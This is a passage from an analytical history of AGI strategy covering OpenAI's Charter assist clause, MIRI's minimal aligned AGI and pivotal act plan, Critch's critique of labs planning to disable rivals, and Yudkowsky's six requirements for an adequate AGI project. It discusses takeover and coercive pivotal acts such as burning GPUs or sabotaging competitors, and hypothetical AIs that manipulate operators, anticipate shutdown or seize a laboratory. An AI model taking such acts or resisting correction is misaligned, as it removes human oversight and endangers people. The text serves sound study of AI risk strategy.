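OpenAI has not clearly withdrawn the clause, and the Charter was still on its website in June 2026. That September, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked the company to confirm in its first annual report on its mission that it still stood by the promise, and to describe how it had prepared to keep it.

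### Whether it could restrain a race

Altman has claimed that the clause makes OpenAI safer. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), he cited it and the profit cap as ways to give the company good incentives. The clause might reassure a rival that OpenAI would help it if OpenAI fell behind, giving the rival less reason to hurry. It also fits Brockman's statement, quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

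The clause has at least given people something to hold OpenAI to in matters of contracts and company structure. Amodei could point to it when he objected to Microsoft's terms, and two attorneys general could insist that the new company keep it. But OpenAI has never publicly named a project that met the clause's conditions, and there is no known case in which the clause made it train a model more slowly.

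The promise could even speed up a race. A laboratory has more to gain from getting close to AGI first if it expects its competitors to then hand over their computers and staff. It also has a reason to look careful, which is easier than being careful.

The argument that OpenAI would never carry out the promise is largely financial. In June, when OpenAI filed confidentially to go public, Fortune (2026) reported that the company was worth $852 billion and seemed to be losing its early lead with consumers and businesses. Lévesque argues that the leading AI companies, whatever their legal structure, end up choosing money over mission when the two conflict.

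The nonprofit still has some power to resist. It chooses the company's directors and has sole authority over "safety and security decisions", although a commentary in Fortune (2026) notes that the company's articles don't define the phrase. It is unclear whether giving up a race would count as one. The chair of the nonprofit's safety committee has testified that the committee twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and met no resistance, and OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 over dangers from its own models. However, stopping for a rival might put the company out of business, which a delay would not do.

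The people making that decision would also have divided loyalties. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors sit on the company's board. One of the two who don't is Paul Christiano, who joined in September. The directors also know that most of those who tried to remove Altman in 2023 soon lost their seats.

OpenAI's promise could still work if OpenAI fell years behind and ran short of money. Its investors might then be glad to merge with the leader, and its researchers and computers could still be useful to a careful project. OpenAI was closest to that position in 2018, when Musk put its chance of being relevant compared with Google at zero and the promise required it to give up very little. The promise is much less likely to work between two strong companies a few months apart, because each would have to give up a real chance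 of winning based on a guess about the other.

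## MIRI's plan for a minimal aligned AGI and a pivotal act

OpenAI's Charter promised to help a careful rival finish first, but it didn't say what that rival should then do about other projects still trying to build AGI. Four months earlier, MIRI had proposed that a careful project build an AGI just capable enough to end the danger from other projects, use it for that, and leave the larger questions about humanity's future until people had time to think about them.

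### From a sovereign AI to one that buys time

A task-directed AGI has a much smaller job than the sovereign AI Yudkowsky wanted in 2004. It carries out only the limited tasks its operators set. Bostrom called this kind of system a genie. The operators would have it solve a few scientific and engineering problems, use the solutions to stabilize the world, and only then start work on a sovereign.

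MIRI didn't announce the change when it happened, so its date is uncertain. In the discussion of *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, one participant recalled a deliberate switch around 2016. Wei Dai thought 2014 or 2015 was more likely, although he was relying on a report he had asked an AI research tool to write.

The reasons are also unclear. A reader of *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, a post by MIRI's Rob Bensinger, complained that MIRI had moved from a one-step plan to a two-step plan without explaining why two steps were better. Bensinger had already told the reader that some of these topics were sensitive and that MIRI had repeatedly failed to find wording it was comfortable publishing.

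MIRI most likely preferred a smaller task to building a sovereign AI because it thought time was short. *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that MIRI's senior staff now thought AGI might come sooner than they had expected. In a few months, AlphaGo had gone from losing to the weakest professional Go players to beating the strongest, without any large new idea. MIRI's researchers still thought there was a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not arrive by 2035, but they considered its arrival before then moderately more likely than they had a year or two earlier. The designers of a sovereign AI have to get a great deal right before switching it on, because nobody is supposed to correct it afterwards, so a smaller task is much more attractive if they don't have time for that.

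### Working backwards from a good future

MIRI set out its new picture in December 2017, under the heading "Strategic background". The chain runs back from the outcome it wanted to work that researchers could start straight away:

1. A good long-run future for all sentient beings. MIRI thought nobody could yet say with confidence what this would look like, and that anyone who rushed to lock in one vision would probably make catastrophic mistakes.
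2. A stable period before that, in which people could improve their judgement and knowledge, and perhaps solve alignment for fully autonomous AI.
3. An end to the acute risk period, which is the time during which anyone's new AGI project could cause an existential catastrophe. While it lasts, people have to make irreversible decisions against a deadline.
4. A technology that can end the acute risk period. MIRI thought several might work, but it didn't list them.
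5. A task-directed AGI to develop that technology. MIRI expected AGI to arrive before anything else that could do the job.
6. A minimal aligned AGI, meaning an aligned AGI with only the capabilities needed to end the acute risk period.
7. A project with a large enough lead, good enough security and leadership, and a thorough understanding of how its own system works.
8. AI designs that make such an understanding possible. Leading researchers would have to steer towards these designs early, because MIRI expected most others to need years of extra work.

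The early steps of the 2017 plan partly address Wei Dai's objection to settling ethics under a deadline. People can wait until the time pressure has gone to decide what humanity should value. Before then, the operators need to agree only on something much narrower, such as a way to stop dangerous AGI projects without doing terrible damage.

MIRI considered this the most likely path to a good outcome, but was not claiming that a good outcome was likely. For example, if humanity had a 10% chance of a good outcome and this path accounted for 60% of that chance, the path would have only a 6% chance of happening. MIRI also thought that other, less likely paths deserved some of the world's effort.

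In *Two clarifications*, Bensinger corrected readers who took the list for MIRI's own plan to build an AGI. MIRI was working on step 8, so that whoever built AGI could choose a design they were able to align. The project in step 7 might be a small start-up or a large international collaboration.

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, was less sure that the institute had given up on building the system itself. She recalled in 2025 that its staff had discussed possible pivotal acts in some detail, but that MIRI's confidentiality made it hard to tell how large a part they expected it to play. The published list fits Habryka's view that MIRI meant to advise whoever built AGI, since the list calls for a project that MIRI didn't think existed.

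### Why the AGI should be minimal

At least two readers also misread "minimal aligned AGI" as "minimally aligned", meaning that developers should do the least safety work they could get away with and then launch. MIRI wanted developers to make alignment their top priority, over-engineer the system for safety, and give it as few capabilities as possible.

Each extra capability gives developers more to align and adds another way to fail. An AGI that designs molecular machines needs to understand chemistry very well, but it may not need to understand its operators' minds. Leaving that ability out removes one way it could manipulate them.

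A reader asked Bensinger whether developers could go ahead despite a known safety problem if they kept their system well below the level of power at which the problem would appear. He thought a project that relied heavily on this would be in a really bad position, because a safe design should fail safely even if the system turns out much smarter than anyone intended. He preferred a system that never searches for solutions its operators don't want over one that searches for them and fails because it lacks the hardware.

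This kind of restraint puts a project at a disadvantage in a race. Taylor recalled that MIRI's researchers expected such a large jump in ability that the first AGI could be far less efficient than it might have been and still do what they needed. In other words, the plan assumed a big lead. If a rival's unrestricted system is only slightly behind, the project with the minimal system may be unable to stop it.

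Another reader doubted that a minimal AGI was possible. Learning arithmetic takes someone from being unable to build a useful calculator to being able to build a perfect one, and general intelligence might also arrive complete. Large language models have made this argument less convincing, because they come in many levels of ability. But their developers can't easily pick which abilities to include, because training on a huge amount of text teaches a model chemistry and psychology together.

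### Knowing what each part of the system is doing

MIRI wanted developers to have what it called a "white-boxed" understanding of the system, which it compared to a security expert's ability to explain why a well-designed program has no unforeseen weaknesses. It also wanted developers to change the system only in ways that left them able to give such an explanation.

For example, the developers of an AGI designing a new material might know that one part predicts how atoms behave, another proposes structures, and a third compares them with the specification. If some part began predicting when the operators would switch the system off, the developers would notice that this had nothing to do with materials. A team that tests only the finished designs could miss this change, since the designs might be excellent.

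The way companies build today's leading AI systems makes MIRI's condition very hard to meet. Companies mostly use gradient descent, which adjusts billions of numbers in small steps until the system's answers improve. Developers choose the training data and goal, but they don't decide what each number will do, and each round of training can change the system in ways nobody has explained. The condition would therefore rule out almost every powerful AI system that exists, unless researchers become far better at working out what happens inside them.

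That is why the choice of design in step 8 mattered so much to MIRI. A project with admirable leaders and a three-year lead could still spend all three years trying to explain its own system if it had reached AGI with a method it didn't understand.

### What counts as a pivotal act

A pivotal act is what the project would do with its AGI to end the acute risk period. The entry *Pivotal act* on Arbital, an online reference work to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily, defines the term more broadly as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later".

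The term originally covered disasters as well, so an AI that killed everyone would have been a pivotal event. This caused confusion, because estimates of how hard a pivotal act would be could differ greatly depending on whether destroying the world counted. An update in the online discussion *launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth* records that Bensinger changed the entry on 16 November 2021 after checking with Yudkowsky. Since then, "pivotal act" has meant a good event that decisively secures a win or drastically raises the chance of one. "Existential catastrophe" covers the bad events, and "astronomically significant event" covers both.

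Arbital sorts some possible events as follows:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Potentially pivotal | Making some people much smarter than anyone who has ever lived; using a limited AGI to copy researchers' minds into computers and run them very fast; using one to prevent hostile superintelligences from arising |
| Borderline | A world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies; a widely used gene therapy that brings everyone up to the equivalent of an IQ of at least 120 |
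| Not pivotal | Curing cancer; proving the Riemann hypothesis; making a billion dollars on the stock market; an expensive and unreliable way to add five IQ points |

Taylor once asked her colleagues at MIRI about using AI to make billions of dollars, and they told her that a pivotal act had to be much bigger than that.

The example of the copied researchers shows how an act can be pivotal without solving alignment. An AGI scans 50 researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed, so each copy gets more than 27 years of working time for every day that passes outside. They might still fail to solve alignment, but they would no longer be racing rivals who think as fast as they do.

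An AI may well be safe if its builders seal it off so thoroughly that it can only prove theorems they chose in advance. A machine checks each proof and then discards it, so the AI has almost no way to influence anyone. Such an AI could advance mathematics, but nobody has found a theorem whose proof would save the world. It is easy to make a system safe if it doesn't have to do anything useful. The hard part is finding an act that is big enough to matter and that an AI can do without needing many other dangerous abilities.

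Arbital's definition is strict because researchers have a reason to stretch it. Someone with a grant for AI safety might prefer to study how robotic cars will affect truck drivers, because they know they can finish that paper. They could justify the topic by arguing that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile, and hostile countries are more likely to race to build AI. The effect on humanity's survival may be real, but it is tiny compared with everything else that affects relations between countries.

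Arbital's strict standard counts raising the chance of a good outcome from 10% to 90% as pivotal, but not raising it from 50% to 51%, even though, with eight billion people alive, a one-point fall in the risk of extinction would save 80 million lives on average. Critics of the term also think that it draws attention to single heroic acts, when engineers usually make a complicated system such as a nuclear power plant safe by adding many layers of protection. Someone who looks only for pivotal acts could overlook 20 modest measures that would together do as much.

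Yudkowsky's usual test of whether an AI is ready for such an act is the strawberry task. The AI has to put two strawberries on a plate, identical at the level of cells but not molecules, and then do nothing else. Copying a strawberry cell by cell takes far better biotechnology than people have, so a weak AI can't do it. The AI must finish without causing harm along the way and then stop, rather than, say, take over the laboratory to make sure nobody moves the plate, but it doesn't need to know what makes a good society. According to *What are "pivotal acts"?*, an alignment method that could reliably get an AI to do this without unwanted side effects could plausibly also work for a pivotal act.

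### Whether anyone has to stop the other projects

The case for using the first AGI to stop everyone else depends on five claims:

- If the first project leaves its rivals alone, one of them will eventually build an AGI that kills everyone.
- No gentler measure will stop them in time.
- A project can prepare to stop them without making the situation more dangerous.
- Stopping them will buy enough time to solve the remaining problems.
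- The first project can align a limited AGI well enough to do it.

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, criticised this reasoning in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He had heard it from dozens of people, at least a dozen of them serious. Critch accepted that unrestrained rivals would probably cause human extinction eventually, but he preferred to ask what "the world" allows rather than what the first group allows.

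A commenter on his post questioned even that, arguing that a project with a safe AGI could help people survive other AIs, for instance by quickly producing vaccines against engineered viruses. The project could also promise to shut down any AI that attacked people, which would deter attacks without harming projects that had done nothing wrong. The commenter later agreed that attack is often easier than defence, and noted that a careful project might not stay ahead long enough to protect anyone.

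How good the defence has to be depends on how long the danger lasts. If each year brings a 5% chance that someone's AGI destroys humanity, humanity has about an 8% chance of surviving for 50 years. If a safe AGI cuts the yearly risk to 0.5%, the chance of survival rises to about 78%. So a good but imperfect defence could provide much of the protection of a pivotal act, though nobody knows whether AI would make such a defence possible.

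Yudkowsky's example of an act that would be big enough was to burn all the GPUs, the chips that companies use to train AI. This was only a stand-in, and Wei Dai says that Yudkowsky had a different act in mind, which he kept secret. In a passage from his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* that Critch quotes in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Yudkowsky argued that no "pivotal weak act" exists, because an AI too weak to be dangerous can't stop every other project, and if people could stop them without AI, they wouldn't need to wait for it. In his example, having GPT-4 post well-argued comments on Twitter might be useful, but it wouldn't prevent Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

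Critch agreed with Yudkowsky that any single act powerful enough to work is also dangerous, but he concluded that people should look for a pivotal process, in which many institutions each do part of the job. He imagined an "AI immune system" with much better security across the internet and a network of devices that could disable computers running rogue AI. Different companies and governments would build different parts. They could start before AGI, because a company that develops a surprising new AI ability can show it to influential outsiders and help them write regulations.

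Yudkowsky answered that this only sounds gentler because it is vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to a country that refused. He wrote that he had chosen to talk about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening any effective plan would be. His questions are hard to answer for Critch's example, but a coercive process can still be safer than a sudden attack by one company, because governments can negotiate over each part, correct mistakes, and refuse to go further.

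Others doubted that governments would act at all. One commenter pointed out that telling a worried researcher that something is the United Nations' job doesn't help if the researcher can't get the United Nations to care. In the Alignment Forum's discussion of the post, alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that Critch had listed the difficulties of acting alone without showing that they were worse than those of getting all the major governments to act together. Critch replied that Wentworth was looking only at the act and ignoring what the project would have to become to carry it out.

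Another commenter argued that a project with less technical ability needs more political ability, and vice versa. Someone who could build a perfectly aligned superintelligence in a basement wouldn't need any political support, while a leader whom the whole world obeyed wouldn't need any advanced AI. Any real plan needs some of both, and by this reasoning every failure in alignment research makes politics more important.

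A year later, one critic of the post admitted in a comment under *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* that they deserved to lose some credit for their earlier doubts. Governments had moved slightly closer to stopping dangerous AI work, though the critic still didn't expect a ban.

### What the intention does to a project and its rivals

Critch's main objection applies long before anyone has an AGI. A project that plans to shut down its competitors by force might hack their computers, send tiny robots to destroy their hardware, flood the public with propaganda against them, or threaten them until they give up. Such a project must hire people willing to take part, and he expected this to damage the project in several ways.

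The project's staff would distrust other institutions, which would then be less willing to help. As the project grew, employees would also begin to distrust one another. A new recruit who questioned the plan might look like a potential traitor, and some people would leave for competitors and take their knowledge of the plan with them. A chief executive would also have reason to worry, because an employee willing to attack other companies for the greater good might one day copy the AGI onto a thumb drive and use it against their own company. If the project built a powerful system, its staff would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them.

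Rivals who heard about the plan would fear for their companies and perhaps their lives. They would try harder to reach AGI first and take more risks with safety, which would worsen the race the plan was meant to end.

These were predictions, and Critch gave no example of a laboratory that had adopted such a plan and suffered for it. He thought it fortunate that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic didn't seem to want one. But the founding of OpenAI supports his prediction about rivals, because it was partly a response to fear of what DeepMind might do with AGI, even though DeepMind had threatened no one.

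Critch thought humanity should develop ways to disable hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI escaping onto the internet, but he didn't want AGI companies to be the ones preparing to use them. Unlike a police force, a company making such plans would be preparing to attack its competitors without public authority, because one of them might be building something dangerous.

Supporters of pivotal acts reply that a "safe" action can mean one that doesn't cause harm or one that prevents it. In the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators prevented harm from bad tests by blocking many tests, but the lack of testing did more harm than the bad tests would have. Similarly, a project that refuses to interfere with its rivals won't cause a disaster itself, but a disaster may still follow. Supporters also worry that if people treat the subject as shameful, a project that needs to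 act will have to improvise at the last minute.

This reply is a good reason to discuss pivotal acts openly, but a weaker reason for a company to plan one, because researchers can study the options without joining an organisation that intends to use them on its competitors.

### How much time it would buy

Wei Dai's simpler objection to burning the GPUs was that the race would begin again the next day, with everyone building new ones. He thought the act Yudkowsky had kept secret probably had similar problems.

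The project could use its AGI to destroy the new chips too, but it would then have to watch the world's factories for years, tell dangerous chips from harmless ones, and keep using force against people who were rebuilding their property. That is much closer to running Goertzel's AI nanny than to completing one limited task and stopping. Copying researchers into computers avoids some of this, because the copies could think fast enough to notice dangerous projects early and intervene in fewer places. However, it requires an AGI that can copy a human mind accurately, and people who remain sane and trustworthy after thousands of years of experience.

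A delay might still be worthwhile. One participant in the discussion about semiconductor factories argued that a person who expected AI to kill everyone within six months to two years should regard ten extra years as pivotal, because researchers would have five to 20 times as long to solve alignment. Another thought the world would be different after ten years but not obviously better. Both could be right, since ten years would be enough if researchers had a plan they could finish in that time, but without a plan the delay would only postpone the disaster.

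Even if outside competition ended permanently, people might not have much time. The project's operators might fall out with one another, fear that someone would seize control of the AGI, or face billions of people demanding cures that a more powerful system could provide. Under such pressure, they might switch on a sovereign AI after two years instead of 200.

Suppose they hold a worldwide vote on what the sovereign should aim for before building it. The winning proposal is to satisfy everyone's preferences, weighting each person equally. Nobody notices that the chosen method of adding up preferences will lead the AI to gently persuade people to have fewer and fewer children, until none are born. The pivotal act worked and the engineers built exactly what the voters chose, but humanity dies out because it had too little time to examine the choice. If this kind of time pressure is likely,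 people should start studying what a sovereign AI ought to aim for before anyone has a task-directed AI.

MIRI's plan partly allows for this, since it treats a stable period as a separate step from ending the acute risk period. But its list of steps doesn't explain how people would keep the period stable, or who would have the authority to tell impatient people to wait.

### How MIRI gave the plan up

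MIRI's own research addressed the remaining claim, that a project could align a limited AGI in time. From 2017 it looked for a new basis for building AI that didn't rely on gradient descent and that developers could understand from the start. It kept most of this research private, partly to avoid helping anyone reach AGI sooner. Its spending rose from about $1.9 million in 2017 to just over $7.4 million in 2020, although some of the 2020 increase came from moving staff during the pandemic.

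In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He wasn't sure whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. They had also been moving too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. Some researchers left, some tried to rescue the project, and others looked for something new.

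This was a serious setback for the whole chain. Without a design that developers could understand, a project would have to align a system built with gradient descent and probably face the long delays that step 8 was meant to avoid. MIRI didn't find anyone else's approach much more promising.

In a group conversation in September 2021, an invited guest asked Yudkowsky whether the main obstacle was technical or social. He said it was technical. Even if a handful of leading projects cooperated perfectly, somebody else would build an AGI between three months and two years later, and he didn't think the leaders could align a system powerful enough to prevent that in the time they had. "I don't actually see a way out through hard work alone," he said, in a remark MIRI later quoted.

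The guest answered that this sounded like a social problem, because everyone could survive if humanity agreed not to build AGI. Yudkowsky thought that much agreement was too far-fetched to plan around, so he thought only the technical problem might be solvable. His view depended on how much cooperation he thought possible, and within two years he and his colleagues had become slightly more hopeful about cooperation.

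In 2023, MIRI adopted a new main aim: to get the world's major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people until humanity understood it far better and could keep it away from careless or malicious users. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, explained that the institute had previously had much more hope of using an aligned AI to deal with other people's AGI projects, despite little technical progress. Some staff had also found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they expected, and worried that building an AGI that could destroy the world might take few or no further breakthroughs.

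The public was more receptive than MIRI had expected. In March 2023 *TIME* published Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, which called on governments to "Shut it all down" and to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary to reduce the risk from large AI training runs. The article was the magazine's most-read page for a week. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Later that year, the US Senate majority leader opened a forum by asking the guests how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday.

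MIRI had given up a strategy that one group could carry out alone for one close to the kind Yudkowsky had dismissed in 2008, which needs everyone to cooperate. If governments wouldn't agree to stop AI development right away, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or halt the whole field later.

Under the new strategy, MIRI still wanted, as it had in 2017, to end the acute risk period first and leave the largest decisions until afterwards, but it no longer needed an aligned AGI to do this. Habryka considers an international ban a pivotal act in its own right. Soares and Yudkowsky now thought that people at their present level of ability shouldn't try to align superintelligence. They wanted to make some humans much smarter, perhaps by copying their minds into computers, and let those people solve alignment.

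Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the change. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, thought it should keep a substantial focus on research, especially work that could support safety standards. She also thought that persuading scientists and AI companies would achieve more over the following one to three years than hoping for major regulation. Bourgon himself thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but wrote that "all other plans we know of seem even less likely to succeed".

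## Yudkowsky's six requirements for an adequate project

MIRI's plan needed an "operationally adequate" project to carry it out, and in December 2017 MIRI promised to say more about what such a project would look like. Yudkowsky had written a detailed answer the month before, after an AI researcher asked him to list the qualities of a good AGI project. The researcher asked because Yudkowsky often complained that people who wanted to serve the common good had no project to join.

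MIRI's staff tried for years to revise Yudkowsky's answer into a version they were happy with, then published it almost unedited in May 2022. By then, Rob Bensinger thought no AGI project was close to adequate on all six requirements.

### What counts as adequate

The researcher asked what would count as minimal, adequate and good performance on each requirement. Yudkowsky preferred to divide projects sharply into adequate and inadequate, but he described several levels, of which "token" and "improving" are both inadequate.

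| Requirement | Token | Improving | Adequate | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Nobody in control opposes the idea of aligning AGI or wants to put one in every household | A contract gives control of the code, and of any running AGI, to a group that understands alignment instead of to the board | Everyone in command, including every board member, understands how hard and dangerous alignment is | No local authority might step in and undo the safety measures |
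| Research closure | Staff accept that some people want secrecy, and a researcher can avoid publishing at moderate personal cost | With the leaders' approval, one group keeps its work from everyone else | Everyone agrees with secrecy, and people see only what they need to | Not given |
| Operational security | Strangers can't wander through the building | The project encrypts its files, staff on secret work sign confidentiality agreements, and "your little brother" can't steal anything | Major governments can't steal the work unnoticed without an unusual effort | Military or national-security grade |
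| Common good commitment | Leaders don't praise dictatorship, and they make vague promises to share the benefits | Leaders openly want to be good to people, and would release a cancer cure if they were in a position to | Leaders have an explicit long-run goal like CEV, and for now put not harming humanity first | Not given |
| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely understand that an AI won't automatically do what its owner wants | The safety team's work is neither obvious nor wrong, and leaders expect alignment to take some extra effort | The technical lead can invent deep new safety measures and has almost unlimited influence | Not given |
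| Resources | The project has enough money, talent and computing power to attract more | It matches Facebook's AI laboratory of 2017, and can get a year ahead on an unusual goal if DeepMind doesn't compete | It has a two-year lead on everyone, which rivals might not close even if they tried | Much of the field supports this one project, and its main competitors lack its money or its talent |

Trustworthy command covers practical power as well as legal ownership. In December 2015, Musk had apparently wanted to publish the code of even superhuman AI. Yudkowsky thought that if Musk could sway a majority of OpenAI's board, the company didn't reach even the token level of trustworthy command. An adequate board would also not object if the technical leaders were ready to erase the disks should the board suddenly decide to release the AI.

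For adequate security, the project has to run its AGI in an airgapped server room (one with no outside network connection) with security-cleared guards inside. It can't rent computers from Amazon. All staff go through screening like that for a government security clearance.

That screening may be weaker than it sounds. The commenter lc pointed out that clearances mainly filter out likely spies, by looking for thrill-seekers and people who break rules, and don't show whether someone can keep a secret in conversation. He suggested testing this by offering an employee a bonus for getting confidential information out of a colleague in another section, then seeing whether the colleague reports the questions.

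Need-to-know rules matter because a company can keep its work from the public while letting far too many employees understand it. In the 2021 *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky imagined an AI company where 150 people knew the important ideas and every system administrator could copy the models. Some of them would talk to outsiders over a beer, and others might take copies once a crisis began. He wanted DeepMind to let researchers form small closed groups and earn promotions for discoveries they never published. Otherwise, they would keep publishing because their salaries and status depended on it, and each publication would bring AGI closer.

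For an adequate alignment mindset, Yudkowsky wanted someone with a security mindset, which people in computer security use to build systems that hold up against an intelligent attacker. According to *Security Mindset*, this means finding a positive argument that the system is secure, based on as few assumptions as possible, each very certain. Listing known attacks and blocking each one isn't enough.

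A project with this mindset would write its assumptions down as plain statements of fact and keep checking that they were still true. "No part of the AI can change the program that reports to its operators" is a much more useful assumption to write down than "The AI will behave well", because an engineer can test it and find out if it has stopped being true.

### Why the project needs a two-year lead

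In February 2017, Yudkowsky had estimated in Arbital's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* that a careful project would take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less, than a careless one with the same ideas and computing power. The careful project would need at least three years if the careless one needed two, and at least eight if it needed six. A two-year lead would therefore always cover the minimum extra time.

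This minimum is low because the careful project in this comparison hurries wherever it can and needs only a better than 25% chance of success. It still has a lot of extra work to do. Its programmers might build a second AI to inspect the first, and have people approve every major action. They can't let the AI redesign parts of itself that they need to understand, so they have to write those parts themselves. When something strange happens, they have to stop and find out why instead of trying patches until the system runs again.

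Yudkowsky's evidence came from other kinds of engineering. NASA has written almost error-free software for some projects at about 100 times the usual cost per line. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, keep it much smaller than its competitors so that they can review all the code. These cases make it hard to believe that alignment would take no extra time, but they can't establish whether the delay would be two years or ten.

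MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky's November 2017 dialogue, argues that even if careful engineers work faster because they make fewer mistakes, anyone can take their method and make it faster still by leaving out the care. That is true if the careless project has the same methods, which is one reason Yudkowsky wanted the careful project to keep its methods secret.

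### The year in which a leak is fatal

Yudkowsky expected the careful project to spend at least a year with an AGI that was powerful enough to destroy the world but not yet aligned well enough to safely stop other people from building dangerous AGIs. During that year, anyone with a copy of the code could remove its safeguards, give it more computing power and cause a catastrophe immediately.

This explains why he set the security threshold at major governments. Even governments that understand the danger might not keep the code under control. In the 2021 discussion, he imagined Chinese, Russian and French intelligence services each stealing it. China and Russia sensibly decide not to run it, but France gives it to three French companies. Suppose four governments have copies, and each has an 80% chance of not running the code for the whole year. The chance that all four hold back is only 41%,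 rising to 81% if each has a 95% chance. In practice, a government that didn't trust the other three to wait might be less likely to wait itself.

Leaked ideas could be almost as dangerous as leaked code. Yudkowsky estimated that if a project's key ideas and lessons got out, others could use about 10% as much labor, and less time, to build an AGI that nobody could align. If the careful project employed 300 researchers for four years, or 1,200 researcher-years, a rival that knew which ideas worked could build its AGI with 60 researchers in two years. Yudkowsky didn't explain how he reached 10%. A large reduction is plausible because the rival would avoid most of the failed experiments and all of the alignment work, but limited computing power might still slow it down.

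A project therefore has to start keeping secrets years before it builds AGI, when nobody can be sure which ideas will matter and secrecy does the most harm to its researchers' careers. Yudkowsky thought that if it published everything until the last few months, other groups would need only about three more months to catch up.

### The operators' veto

Yudkowsky thought a commitment to the common good mattered, even though it might seem less urgent than security, because the project would remain in control long after the first AGI finished its one limited task. The larger decisions were supposed to be left for later.

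Yudkowsky argues that a minimal AGI would be too weak to defend itself or anyone else against a true superintelligence, because its builders would have given up a lot of power to keep it understandable. Someone would therefore have to make sure that nobody builds a superintelligence. If other groups had their own AGIs, the first project would have to watch them so closely that it would be simpler and safer to do their work for them. Every use of advanced AI would then need permission from the first project's leaders.

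The leaders could forbid people to copy their minds into computers or make themselves more intelligent, and could refuse to ever build a sovereign AI. Yudkowsky feared a future in which 99.9% of thinking beings had no civil rights because people on Earth had once decided that minds running on computers didn't count. He thought this was plausibly much worse than extinction. Even a democratic decision wouldn't reassure him, because almost none of the beings affected would have had a vote.

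Mitchell Porter, another commenter, doubted that any small group could hold such a position safely, even the United Nations Security Council. He thought the group would be greatly tempted to use its AGI for purposes other than stopping dangerous projects, and would become a kind of world government. He preferred to work out CEV before AGI arrived, so that whoever built AGI would know what to do with it.

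Bensinger agreed that the danger was serious but thought Porter's alternative was much harder to achieve. He expected that designing a sovereign AI properly would take decades of experience with working AGIs. Rushing it would also give someone control over the future, with less time to decide how to use it. This is a good argument for a pause, but it gives the public no protection if the operators decide not to end the pause. As Forethought later wrote in *AGI and World Government*, the first project might give power back to others, but that would be its own choice.

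### What happens when projects merge

Yudkowsky argued that when two projects merge, the result is only as good as the weaker one. If a project with "adequate" secrecy joins one rated "improving", the secretive researchers become a closed group inside an open organisation, which is the definition of "improving". If one project screens its staff thoroughly and the other only has them sign confidentiality agreements, the merged project includes unscreened people.

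Consider two imaginary projects, each adequate on half of the six requirements:

| Requirement | Project A | Project B | After a merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Adequate | Improving | Improving |
| Research closure | Adequate | Improving | Improving |
| Operational security | Improving | Adequate | Improving |
| Common good commitment | Adequate | Improving | Improving |
| Alignment mindset | Improving | Adequate | Improving |
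| Resources | Improving | Adequate | At least adequate |

The rule doesn't hold for resources. Yudkowsky wrote that similar remarks applied to the other requirements, but he also said that a project could reach adequate resources by merging with DeepMind. A merger combines the projects' money, computers and researchers. The rule is also too strict for alignment mindset if the better technical lead takes charge of the merged project. But for the other four requirements, one careless person can undo the work of many careful ones.

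The merged project can be less secure than either original project. Suppose A has 100 unscreened employees, each with a 1% chance of leaking its secrets in a year, and B has 100 screened employees, each with a 0.1% chance. A has a 37% chance of avoiding a leak that year, and B has a 90% chance. If they merge and everyone can see everything, the chance falls to 33%. B could keep its most sensitive work in a separate group, but then A's researchers couldn't help with it.

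This is a serious problem for plans that rely on cooperation. Bostrom wanted rivals to combine so that they could slow down, and OpenAI promised to help a careful project finish first. Either plan would give the careful project more time and computing power, but the project might lose its secrecy or cautious leadership. Yudkowsky's suggestion for OpenAI was more drastic. With enough money, he would start a separate organisation with the researchers who could pass screening, and recruit from there.

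### How he rated DeepMind and OpenAI

Yudkowsky didn't grade either company on every requirement, but he clearly preferred DeepMind, which was the obvious candidate for adequate resources. If it also created a closed group with adequate security, a real alignment mindset and trustworthy leaders, he thought it "might be possible to save the Earth". He considered common good commitment one of the easier requirements to meet, but both companies had a long way to go on it, and a mission statement about moral humility wouldn't be enough.

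Yudkowsky put OpenAI further behind on several requirements. He would have given it a token score for resources, based on its funding and researchers, if it had been adequate on the other five. He thought its safety research was significantly better than DeepMind's, but that none of it would help with a serious AGI.

Neither company had risen above the bottom of what Yudkowsky called the logistic success curve for alignment mindset. The November 2017 dialogue explains the curve using odds. If the odds against a project are a million to one, good advice that multiplies its odds of success by five changes them to 200,000 to one against, and its chance of success still rounds to 0.0%. If the project starts with a 15% chance, the same fivefold improvement in its odds raises the chance to 47%. Advice and money therefore make almost no difference unless a project already has most of what it needs.

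The curve also makes it hard to tell whether a nearly hopeless project is improving. A company could hire a safety team, encrypt its files and write a better mission statement, all of which Yudkowsky would welcome, and still have almost no chance of success by his estimate. But he had no way to measure these chances. Someone who thought alignment was easier could put DeepMind's chance at 15% instead of one in a million, and the same curve would then be a reason to help DeepMind.

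### Why he opposed a global Manhattan Project

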